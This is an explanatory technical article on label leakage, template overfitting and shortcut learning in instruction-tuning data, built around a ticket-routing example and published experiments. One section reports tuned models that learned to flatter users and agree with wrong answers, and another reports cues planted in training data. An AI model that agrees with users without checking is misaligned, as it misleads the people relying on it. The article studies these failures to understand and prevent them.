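# Label leakage and template overfitting in instruction-tuning datasets

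## What instruction tuning is and how its data can go wrong

Instruction tuning is further training of a language model on prompts paired with desired responses. It starts from a base model, a network trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a customer's complaint, a base model may continue the complaint, since such text often continues that way. Developers use instruction tuning to make the model answer the prompt instead, in this case by replying to the customer.

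The usual method of instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of a reference response, token by token, given the prompt. Further stages often follow, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for people who train models, gives the order as SFT, preference training, then reinforcement learning. In preference training, the model sees pairs of its own answers, each labeled with the answer people preferred. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good outcomes, which a program can judge for mathematics or code. At any of these stages, the response may include a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the final answer.

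Instruction data often start life as something else. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis and turned their examples into plain-language requests. For each dataset they wrote ten templates by hand. A template is the fixed wording and layout of a prompt, with gaps for the details of each example. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) treats it as a function, which takes a raw input X and its label Y (the correct answer) and returns a written instruction x and an expected response y:

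$$T: (X, Y) \mapsto (x, y)$$

The template receives the label as well as the input because it must produce the response. But this definition doesn't prevent Y from leaking into x.

### One training example

Suppose a broadband company wants a model that reads support tickets and names the team that should handle each one. It has thousands of closed tickets on file, so it builds its training set out of those. Here is one prompt, with the inserted details in italics and the template in ordinary type:

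> Read the support ticket and name the team that should handle it. Choose from Billing, Network and Accounts.
>
> Ticket: *My connection has dropped every few minutes since this morning. I have restarted the router twice.*
>
> Product: *Home broadband*
>
> Closed by: *Network*

The response is the sentence "Network should handle this ticket." The label is the one word in it that a scorer checks, Network.

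The company in this example is invented, but Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu (2026) describe a real ticket-routing model from Nokia Bell Labs in *TeleDoCTR*. They tuned it with a single fixed template that includes the request "Predict the team that is responsible for solving the given ticket." They had 299,495 ticket-team pairs, with 11 possible labels. The ticket fields they list (product, hardware unit, software build, title, problem description, log excerpts) all describe the problem, and the report that engineers write while solving it is a separate record.

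The broadband company was less careful and included the "Closed by" field in its training prompts. Staff fill in this field only after they have resolved the problem, so it contains a team's name in every training prompt but is empty when the model is given a new ticket.

### Three flaws in the tickets

The "Closed by" field is a case of label leakage, which is information in a training example that gives away the label and will be missing in real use. A customer who writes "I think this is a network fault" also gives the label away, but this isn't leakage, because customers will still write such things after launch and the model can use them. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage similarly, as information about the target that should not legitimately be available. Even a sensible-looking field can easily leak the label. In a medical example from *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting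 standards for science that uses machine learning, a model predicted hypertension from data that included whether the patient took drugs for hypertension. A doctor assessing a new patient has no such data.

A field can leak the label without copying it. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) separates direct leakage, where a field holds the label itself, from indirect leakage, where a field carries information about the label in some other form. For example, a ticket number that starts with a different digit for each team reveals the team indirectly. Running text can also leak labels. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) inspected two widely used legal datasets in which a model must predict which statutes apply from a description of the case. Some of the descriptions cited those statutes by number. The description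 of a case that has not yet reached a court would not include these numbers, so Pawar and colleagues masked every number in the text before their own experiments.

Labels can also leak into the reasoning. Suppose the company pays someone to write chains of thought for its responses, and the writer can see which team closed each ticket. One ticket reads only "nothing works since Tuesday". The writer sees that Network closed it and writes "this points to a fault on the line, so Network should handle it", though nobody could have deduced that from the ticket. Training on many such responses gives a model practice in writing confident steps towards answers that the prompt does not support.

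Another problem with the company's data is that every prompt makes the request in the same words. Template overfitting is learned behaviour that depends on the training template and fails when its wording or meaning changes. A member of staff might type "Who should deal with this?" and get worse answers, though the request is the same. Or someone might keep the layout but ask which team should *not* handle the ticket, and the model might name the team that should. Because the request never varies in training, it gives no hint as to which team is right, so the model doesn't need to use it. Having only one template is the extreme case. By contrast, *FineInstructions* (2026) generated about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them.

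Finally, the company trained only on tickets under 60 words to save computing time, while live tickets include forwarded email threads of a thousand words. This is a length mismatch, a difference between training and use in the length of prompts, responses or reasoning, or in the number of steps a problem needs. The rule "go by the first complaint" works on short tickets with a single complaint. But if a customer disputes a bill, gets a refund, and then reports a dropped connection in the same thread, the rule sends a network fault to Billing. Some limit on length is normal in this kind of training (Wei and colleagues used 1,024 tokens for the input and 256 for the response), so a mismatch can arise without anyone making an obvious mistake.

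The filled-in field and the position of the complaint are both surface cues, features of the text that predict the label in the training data but are not part of the task.

### Other uses of the word "leakage"

The literature uses "leakage" for several things. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), a study of software engineering benchmarks, defines data leakage as the presence of evaluation data in a model's training data, whether word for word or in an equivalent form. A clearer name for this is benchmark contamination. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "leakage" more broadly, for anything in an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have, and treats contamination as one form of it.

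In the broadband company's case, contamination would mean that the same ticket appears in both the training set and the test set, so the model can recall its answer. Removing the duplicates would fix this but leave "Closed by" in place. A leak of private data is a separate problem, in which the model might repeat a customer's phone number from a training ticket. That harms the customer and can happen whether or not the model routes tickets well.

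Another use of the term "label leakage" can mislead. *Towards Locally Deployable Fine-Tuned Causal Large Language Models for Mode Choice Behaviour* (2025), which tunes models to predict how people choose to travel, uses the term for cases where the true answer appears in the text the model receives and the model can copy it. Its remedy is to compute the training loss on the answer alone. This is common practice, and Trabelsi and Uzunalioglu do the same, but it would not help the broadband company, because the model would still read "Closed by: Network" before it answered.

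### Reasoning and pattern-matching

People often say that such flaws make a model pattern-match instead of reason. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) reviews the definitions of reasoning in the research literature and concludes that the term's meaning is not at all clear. A behavioural definition avoids some of the dispute because it makes no claim about what happens inside the network. In this sense, a model reasons about a task to the extent that its answer changes when the relevant content changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. It pattern-matches to the extent that its answer follows surface cues.

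*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of test for whether a model responds to the right changes in its input. Invariance tests make an edit that shouldn't change the answer. For example, swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline should leave the predicted sentiment the same. Directional tests make an edit that should change the answer in a known way. If two questions both ask how many people live in England, and one is edited to ask about Turkey, a model that detects duplicates should stop classifying them as duplicates. Neither test needs a labelled dataset, because the tester compares the model's answers before and after the edit.

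Invariance and directional tests are both needed, because a model that answers "Network" to everything passes every invariance test, and a model that changes its answer whenever a word changes will pass many directional ones. For the ticket classifier, a revealing test is to replace the dropped connection with a double charge on an invoice and leave "Closed by: Network" in place. A model that relies on the described problem should now answer "Billing", while one that copies the field will still answer "Network".

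The definition yields a rate for one task and one set of edits, and a model can do well on some edits and badly on others. Models also vary from run to run on identical input, so some flips are not caused by the edit. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured that background disagreement first and compared its rewording results against it. People fail these tests too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), human accuracy on everyday problems varied greatly with details that should have made no difference. A failed test is therefore evidence about a model's reliability on the task, but much weaker evidence that the model works differently from people.

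### Why an ordinary test set misses the flaws

The standard way to check a trained model is to hold back a random part of the data and score the model on it. Suppose the company holds back 2,000 of its 10,000 closed tickets. Those 2,000 also have the "Closed by" field filled in, carry the same fixed request, and are at most 60 words long.

A model that copies the field scores 100% on this test, while one that ignores the field and reads the ticket might score 85%, since some tickets are ambiguous. A company that picks its model by test score will therefore pick the one that copies, even though the field is empty on the live queue and the model will have nothing to copy. The test also fails to reveal the other two flaws, because it includes no long prompts and none that word the request differently.

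Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the general point with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this: go by shape, go by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. Test pictures with the same arrangement cannot distinguish the three, however many of them there are. The network had in fact learned location, which came out only when the researchers moved the shapes. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, state the condition formally. The ordinary test assumes

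$$P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) = P_{\text{test}}(X, Y)$$

that is, inputs and labels occur together in the test data just as they did in training. A high score supports the model only for as long as that equation holds in use, and each of the three flaws is a way for it to fail.

More careful splits only partly solve the problem. One of the legal datasets that Pawar and colleagues examined uses cases up to 2016 for training and cases from 2017 on for testing. That guards against some problems, but it doesn't remove statute numbers from the text. Wei and colleagues held out whole types of task, so they tested a model on inference between sentences only if its tuning data contained no such task. This is a much better test, because a cue peculiar to one dataset cannot carry over to a type of task that the model never trained on. Still, the same researchers wrote the templates on both sides of the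 split, so the test would not reveal a habit of phrasing they all shared.

### Kinds of evidence

The usual score cannot settle the question, so other evidence is needed. Theoretical analysis of the training loss can show which rules it favours in a simplified setting, for instance that copying "Closed by" fits the training labels as well as any rule could. Finding out whether a real network of a given size learns that rule requires training such networks.

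In a controlled training experiment, the company would train two models on the same tickets, one with the field and one without, and could attribute a consistent gap between them to the field. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 paired comparisons of this kind on tabular data, covering five types of leakage. Sharma acknowledges that such a benchmark is valuable because it supports causal conclusions, but that real leaks are often messier than the ones an experimenter plants.

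An audit examines the dataset without testing any particular deployed model. One example is the partial-input test, which checks whether the label can be predicted from a part of the example that should not suffice, such as the ticket number alone. If it can, the dataset contains a cue that a model could exploit, though a model trained on the full prompts may not rely on it. Studies of released models start with a failure in a system that people use and work back to the training data. They are more realistic than experiments with planted leaks, but where a developer has not published the data, the cause may remain a guess.

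Tests that reword or alter the question require only access to the model, and they measure its behaviour directly. On their own, they cannot identify which flaw, if any, caused an answer to change, because the edit may just have made the question harder. Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing reworded versions of similar difficulty and looking at which way the answers changed. If difficulty were the cause, most changes should have been from right to wrong, but for the models they tested, nearly as many were from wrong to right.

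## Why the training loss favours surface cues

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to lower one number, the average of −log p(response | prompt) over the training examples. For N examples, with prompts x and reference responses y, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here θ denotes the model's weights, and p is the probability the model assigns to the whole reference response. This probability is a product over the response's tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Some trainers also include the prompt tokens in the loss, and a later section covers that variant.

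Every response in the broadband company's data has the form "Network should handle this ticket." After a little training, the model gives the words after the team's name a probability close to 1, because they never change. Nearly all the remaining loss comes from the name, so the company is in effect training a classifier.

If a model uses only some feature C of the prompt to predict the label Y, the lowest average loss it can reach is

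$$H(Y \mid C) = H(Y) - I(Y; C)$$

H(Y) is the loss of a model that predicts from label frequencies alone. I(Y; C), the mutual information, measures how much the feature C reveals about the label in the training data, and is zero only when the two are statistically independent. So any feature that predicts the label can lower the loss, whether or not it will exist after launch.

### A worked example with four labels

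Suppose the company adds a fourth team, Hardware, and each team receives a quarter of the tickets. The first digit of the ticket number matches the right team for 90% of the training tickets. A model that goes by the digit alone does best if it gives probability 0.9 to the team that the digit indicates and splits the other 0.1 evenly. Such a model is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Its loss is

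$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{3} \approx 0.43 \text{ nats}$$

Another model ignores the digit and works from the complaint. It is right 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other teams, and its loss is

$$-0.7 \ln 0.7 - 0.3 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.94 \text{ nats}$$

Guessing costs ln 4, or about 1.39. Then the company changes its numbering system and the first digit becomes random:

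| Model | Loss in training (nats) | Accuracy in training | Accuracy once the digit is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 1.39 | 25% | 25% |
| Reads the complaint | 0.94 | 70% | 70% |
| Follows the digit | 0.43 | 90% | 25% |
| Weighs both | 0.33 | 90% | 25% |

The follower's loss after the change is about 2.58, much worse than guessing, because it is still 90% confident in the digit.

The last row assumes that the digit and the complaint mislead independently of each other. When they point to different teams, the best weighting on the training data gives 75% to the digit's team and 19% to the complaint's. This model therefore always answers with the digit's team, and its answers never reflect its ability to read complaints. Training also does little to encourage that ability, because reading the complaint lowers the loss by only 0.11 nats when the digit is present, compared with 0.45 nats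 when there is no cue. With a perfect leak such as the "Closed by" field, copying brings the loss to zero, so reading the complaint cannot reduce it further.

A cue can even be independent of the prompt's content. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) describes a model trained to reason in internal vectors instead of words, using four-option questions where C was the right answer 75% of the time. The model could bring its loss on the answer letter down to 0.84 by always favouring C, without reading the question. After this training, about 70% of its wrong answers were C, against roughly 30% for the original model.

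Reinforcement learning has the same problem as SFT, since a model earns the reward for a correct answer even when it got the answer from a cue. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) compares the two methods on questions about what characters in a story believe. Under both methods, training data with shortcuts inflated accuracy on similar questions and harmed generalization.

### Which rule training finds first

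These figures compare finished models, but training has to reach one of them in small steps. For each example, the push on the correct label's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. At p = 0.25 the push is 0.75, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.1. Once the model can confidently predict a ticket's label from the digit, that ticket contributes little to learning anything else. Researchers call this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with points on a plane. After a slight shift let a small network separate the two classes by horizontal position alone, the network ignored vertical position, which it had used before.

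A model can rely on a surface cue even when a more reliable feature is available. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), a linear model could use either a feature that always gave the right label or a stronger signal that usually did. With ordinary training, it relied more on the stronger signal and memorised the exceptions. The training loss was around one billionth, so stopping training too early does not explain the result.

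LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a two-layer network can learn a surface cue first and that this suppresses the true rule. Each input is a list of values, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, and the third value is a cue that matches the label in most examples. After training on enough data to learn the rule if there were no cue, the network is almost always right when the cue matches the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. The proof requires the share of examples where the cue doesn't match the label to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a fixed share, they report preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule as well, though it doesn't forget the cue.

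### Prompts that never vary

Template overfitting needs a different argument, because a request that never changes cannot help predict the answer. Split each prompt into a request r and a ticket z. In the company's data, r is always the same sentence r₀, so the loss involves only p(y | r₀, z). Now compare a model that follows the request with one that ignores it and always names the team that should handle the ticket. If they give the same probabilities for r₀, their losses are identical on every training example, and adding more tickets with the same request would not separate them. They can differ only when the request changes, for example to ask which team should *not* handle the ticket.

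Both models fit the data equally well, so the data cannot determine which one training produces. This is called underdetermination. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. If two rules disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, any learning method given fewer than 1/(2ε) examples will, for at least one of the rules, have at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify it when it is the right one. If one request in 1,000 asked which team should not handle the ticket, this minimum would be 500 examples. With a fixed template, ε is zero, so no number of examples is enough.

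Rewording the request is only a partial fix. If the company writes fifty versions that all mean the same thing, a model that ignores them is still right every time. The rewordings do penalise a model that works only with the original sentence. But to penalise ignoring the request, the data must include requests that call for different answers to the same ticket. (The Sokoban experiment, described later, compares fixed and varied prompts in trained models.)

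### The objection from pretraining

Before tuning, a base model has already trained on a vast number of requests and replies, and can often follow an instruction to some extent. If the model already uses the request to produce its reply, training on a fixed template does not push it to ignore the request, because using the request does not increase the loss on the training examples.

This is a good objection to the claim that fixed templates *must* produce a model that ignores instructions. The underdetermination argument shows only that the data cannot force the model to read the instruction. However, the data also cannot ensure that a model that already reads instructions will keep doing so. The same weights handle every request, so an update that makes the model more likely to name a team after r₀ may also make it more likely to name one after other requests.

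*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied how fine-tuning affects the existing abilities of small artificial models. In one task, a model that could already count one symbol in a string was tuned to count another. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the tuning data, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old symbol and adding a constant. Across the paper's experiments, tuning rarely altered the underlying ability. It typically added a thin "wrapper" on top, and a little further training brought the old behaviour back. If large models work similarly, an instruction-tuned model may keep the ability to read requests but not use it.

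Pretraining may also help a model pick up a cue. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, split the loss approximately into two terms. The first is the loss from predicting the task content, T, and the second is the loss from predicting S given T, where S is an incidental property that the training examples share, such as a persona or a political slant. The pretrained model can already do some of the task, so the first term produces moderate gradients. It assigns no special probability to S appearing with T, so the second term produces large gradients. They prove that the main direction of the weight change reveals S under certain assumptions, but one of these is that the cue's gradient is much larger than the task's, so the theorem does not prove that cues dominate in general. A cue also does not have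 to be unexpected for a model to use it. A base model could probably copy the name from "Closed by: Network" before any tuning, whereas it would have to learn what the first digit of a ticket number means.

Evidence from pretrained models is mixed. *Think Twice* (2023) compares question-answering models and finds that larger ones with more pretraining mostly relied less on known cues. Of two models tuned on many tasks, Flan-T5 came close to the human level of reliance on cues, while T0 relied on them more than models tuned on a single biased dataset.

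Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether tuning a pretrained model will add a cue to its existing abilities or replace them with the cue. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports both outcomes in one model, tuned to answer questions about videos. On one test, seeing the video improved the model's accuracy more after tuning than before. On another, standard accuracy was the same as the base model's, which hid a change in how the model answered. Its accuracy from the text alone had risen by 17.0 points, so the cue had replaced part of what the model used to get from the video.

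### An early result on logic problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested whether a model would learn a reasoning procedure it could represent. Each problem lists some facts ("Alice is smart") and some rules (if smart and cautious, then sad), and the task is to determine whether a further statement follows. All problems use the same sentence patterns and need at most six steps. Their model was BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. They first set BERT's weights by hand so that each layer carried out one step of deduction. This version solved every problem, so a lack of capacity could not explain any failure after training.

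Two methods generated the problems. Rule-Priority draws facts and rules at random and then works out the answer. Label-Priority first decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules to fit. Either method can produce any problem in the set. BERT trained on Rule-Priority problems scored at least 95.5% at every depth on new problems of the same kind, but 57.3% on six-step Label-Priority problems, not far above chance. BERT trained on Label-Priority problems scored only 53.0% on two-step Rule-Priority problems. Training on a mixture gave high scores on both kinds, but only 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly modified Label-Priority method.

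BERT had learned to use the number of rules as a cue. Adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so a problem with many rules is more likely to have the answer "true". Among Rule-Priority problems with 80 rules, the answer was "true" for 92.7%. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the data so that the rule count barely predicted the answer, accuracy on six-step Label-Priority problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. Balancing three such cues at once would have required generating at least 55 times as many problems as they kept, and they argue that the possible cues are countless. The rule count is not label leakage, because new problems also have one, and its correlation with the answer did not come from a mistake in collecting the data.

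Later work found that writing out the steps can help a model avoid relying on surface cues. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, replicated the failure and then trained a model of similar size to write a whole proof before answering. It still learned cues, and scored 75.2% when trained on Rule-Priority problems and tested on Label-Priority ones. Another version wrote one proof step at a time while a conventional program updated the list of facts. It scored above 99.8% on every combination of training and test data. György and colleagues' model wrote all the steps itself and scored 99.9% on the same transfer. It repeated the full list of known facts after each deduction, which may be why it succeeded where Enström and colleagues' whole-proof model did not. In both studies, a program derived the steps from the facts, unlike a human writer who has already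 seen the label.

Removing cues does not guarantee that a model will learn the task. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, paired Rule-Priority problems with near-copies that had the opposite answer, which cut the correlation between the rule count and the label from 0.277 to 0.019. For models that answered directly, this did not clearly improve accuracy on Label-Priority problems of up to six steps, unless the models also trained on written-out steps, in which case accuracy rose by about 7 points. They suggest that if a model can lower its loss only through cues, removing them leaves it with nothing to learn from.

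Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, identify a condition under which transformers learn a correct algorithm for telling whether a path joins two points in a network. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle paths of up to 3^L links, or nine links for two layers. Training examples within that limit strengthen the correct algorithm, while examples beyond it strengthen a crude rule that two points with many links each are probably connected. When Ye and colleagues removed the examples beyond the limit, standard transformers learned the algorithm too. If the same holds for language tasks, the broadband company could push its model towards surface cues by including tickets that are too hard for it, even if every label is correct and the prompt contains no leak.

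## Experiments with answers leaked into training data

An answer can leak into training data in two ways. The prompt can contain the answer, like the team name in the broadband company's "Closed by" field. Or whoever writes the chain of thought can see the answer, even though the training prompt omits it.

Few published experiments on the first route compare instruction-tuned language models trained with and without the leak, as Sharma's did for tabular data. The closest evidence comes from two small datasets in which the cue is still present at test time but has become misleading.

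### Answers left in the prompt

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems. In some prompts, the user only asks for the divisor. In the others, the user proposes an answer, which is always correct, and asks whether it is right. For example, a user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32, and the assistant praises the user, agrees, and then works through the calculation.

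The tuned model got better at these problems, and also at finding remainders, which never appears as a task in the data. But it agreed with wrong answers more often. Azarbal and colleagues counted such a case only if the model gave the right answer when asked directly, so lack of knowledge can't explain the agreement. The model also became more likely to agree with wrong answers in other mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on questions about capital cities and medical advice. How often it did so varied a lot between training runs.

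In training, the proposed answer is always correct, so it gives away the label, but in real use it may be wrong. No training example penalises agreeing without checking, so the data don't determine whether the model learns to check the answer or simply agree with it. The same problem arises with a fixed request. The written calculation doesn't help much, because the model writes it after agreeing.

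Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* with 1,000 examples, all of which included a proposed answer. Warning the model at test time that the user might be wrong reduced the false agreement only slightly. Adding a sentence such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts, and leaving it out at test time, worked better. Their explanation is that the model then learns to agree when told to, so there is less pressure for it to learn to agree in general. The method is sensitive to wording, however, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

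The other dataset from Wichers and colleagues has a weaker cue. Llama 3 8B Instruct had to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, and each prompt listed the topics of the review, such as food or service. They filtered the training data so that reviews tagged "ambiance" always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The tag therefore narrows down the label without determining it, like the ticket number in the four-label calculation. In the test data, the ambiance reviews had the low ratings instead. The tuned model did much worse on this test than one trained without the correlation. Describing the cue in the training prompts recovered most of the loss. A reversed cue is a harsh test, though, because a model that relies on it makes errors that a blank or random tag would not cause.

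In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on both datasets, then trained them further to give consistent outputs. They tried seven methods for this second stage, most of which train a model on its own answers. With every method, false agreement fell in fewer than half of the runs (12% to 42%), so this kind of further training is more likely to strengthen the habit than remove it. Reliance on the ambiance tag changed little on average. We can't tell from these results how often leaked answers cause the habit, because Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first stage of training failed to produce it.

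### Cues planted in the preferred answers

The response can also contain a cue. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns in training data and compared SFT with two forms of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each answer. The team tuned Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples, which gave 162 tuned models.

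The tasks were answering questions about a document, solving school arithmetic problems, and following constraints such as a maximum sentence length. In one dataset, only the preferred answers contained a date. The table gives the average percent accuracy across the three model sizes as the planted share rises from 10% to 90%.

| Planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: preferred answer contains a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
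| Documents: answer never in the first 30% of the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: preferred answer is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Arithmetic: preferred solution contains a common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: correct results all between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |

Neither the date cue nor the common word changed accuracy much under any method. The models may still have learned these cues, because the scoring checked only correctness, and a model could put a date in every answer and still answer correctly. The large losses came from patterns that affect which answer is right. After training mostly on "no answer", the SFT models' accuracy fell to 10.8%. Of these patterns, the position of the answer in the passage is the most similar to a cue in the prompt. It lowered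 SFT's accuracy by about 12 points but had almost no effect on DPO and KTO.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is the most robust. SFT scored higher on most document tasks, and the preference methods scored higher on arithmetic. On two of the three constraint tasks, accuracy was close to zero for most models at both contamination levels, so little can be learned from those tasks about the cues. The study also has no condition without a planted pattern, so it measures only the effect of increasing contamination.

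### Reasoning written with the answer in view

The second route has been tested more directly. Developers often teach reasoning through distillation, in which a model writes chains of thought and those that reach the correct answer become training data. If the model can't solve a problem, developers commonly show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, measured how much this harms distillation.

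Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, to write the reasoning chains and then trained the same model on them. For each mathematics problem, the model wrote two chains from the problem alone (the blind condition) and two with the correct answer in the prompt and a request to reason towards it (the leaked condition). A program discarded every chain with a wrong final answer. This left 935 problems with at least one correct chain in each condition, and the researchers kept one chain from each condition per problem. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with identical settings, one on the blind chains and one on the leaked chains. Neither copy's prompts included the answers.

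On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the untrained model scored 95.2%. The copy trained on blind chains (the blind student) scored 95.1%, and the copy trained on leaked chains (the leaked student) scored 78.9%. These are averages over three training runs, and the gap was between 15.6 and 16.6 points in every run. The same students also took five other tests:

| Test | Blind student (%) | Leaked student (%) |
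|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (university science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (olympiad-style problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU subset (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The harm generally grew with difficulty. The students scored the same on the easiest level of MATH-500 but differed by 20.1 points on the two hardest levels combined. The differences on the multiple-choice tests were within noise, which Lee and colleagues attributed to those tests needing little derivation. In a separate programming experiment, where the leaked answer was a reference solution, the share of problems solved on a standard test fell from 68.3% to 58.8%, even though every training solution had passed its tests.

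Across eight models that each trained on their own chains, the loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. Qwen3-8B also lost 14.8 points when trained on chains from a Llama-based Nemotron model, so the harm does not depend on a model learning from its own output.

### Stating the answer first

Lee and colleagues looked for traces of the leak in the chains themselves. Their main measure is the answer-first rate, the share of chains that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. For a set of chains C, with pos(c) as the position of the answer's first mention, from 0 at the start of the reasoning to 1 at the end, the rate is

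$$\text{AFR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{pos}(c) < 0.2]$$

The bold 1 equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The rate was 26.6% for the blind training chains and 47.4% for the leaked ones. Some blind chains also meet the condition because an easy problem may need only a line or two of work, and a small number can appear early by chance.

Both students learned to state their final answers early, within the first 20% of the chain. When they solved MATH-500 problems without being shown the answers, the blind student did this in 36.5% of its chains and the leaked student in 48.7%. The leaked student also failed on more problems, so Lee and colleagues repeated the count on the 387 problems that both students and the untrained model solved, and found rates of 35.8% and 45.2%. Part of this gap arises because the leaked student wrote longer chains, so the first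 20% covered more text. When Lee and colleagues counted only answers within a fixed number of characters from the start, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

### Short chains in training, long chains in use

The leaked training chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average than the blind ones. At test time, however, the student trained on leaked chains generated more text than the student trained on blind chains (17,882 versus 13,884 characters per problem) but was less accurate.

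The leaked student probably does worse because its training gives it little practice in searching for answers. Blind chains include the search, with its failed attempts and checks, but a writer who can see the answer can leave most of that out. The student still has to search when the answer is unknown, and it tends to commit to a candidate early and then continue without reaching a conclusion. In 74.2% of its 62 wrong chains, the leaked student stated its answer early. It gave no usable answer within the limit of 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the blind student. Hitting the limit explains only part of the accuracy gap, because on problems where both students gave an answer, the leaked student was still 9.5 points less accurate.

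Lee and colleagues ruled out short training chains as the cause. They cut each blind chain to the length of the leaked chain for the same problem, kept the correct answer, and trained another student on the shortened chains. That student scored 95.0%.

They also divided the leaked chains into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a student on each group. In the first training run, the student trained on the early group reached 64.2% accuracy, and the other student reached 86.2%. Students trained on blind chains for the same two sets of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems did not cause the difference.

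Next they deleted the line that first stated the answer from each of the 438 early chains, about 1.4% of a typical chain. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, which is 83% of the way to the blind score. The rest of each chain still came from a writer who had seen the answer, so most of the damage seems to come from stating the answer too soon rather than from subtler flaws in the reasoning. Chains that state the answer late also do some harm, since the student trained on them scored 8.6 points below its blind counterpart.

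### Changing the instruction but not the answer

In the leaked condition, the writer's prompt contains both the answer and an instruction to reason towards it. To separate their effects, Lee and colleagues kept the answer and changed the instruction. An instruction to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end raised the student's score from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions raised it to 93.7% and 94.3%, the latter less than a percentage point below the blind student's score.

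So seeing the answer does little harm to the training data unless the writer is also working towards it. The answer-first rate also supports this, since it was 36.0% with the instruction to derive first, about halfway between the blind and leaked rates. The most plausible explanation is that asking the writer to arrive at a given answer leads the writer to state it early, and the student copies that.

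The remaining penalty may be slightly larger than it looks. The students for the two neutral instructions were trained with a different memory-saving technique, and a blind student trained the same way scored 96.2% in its only run. The better neutral instruction still led to a score about 2 points lower than that.

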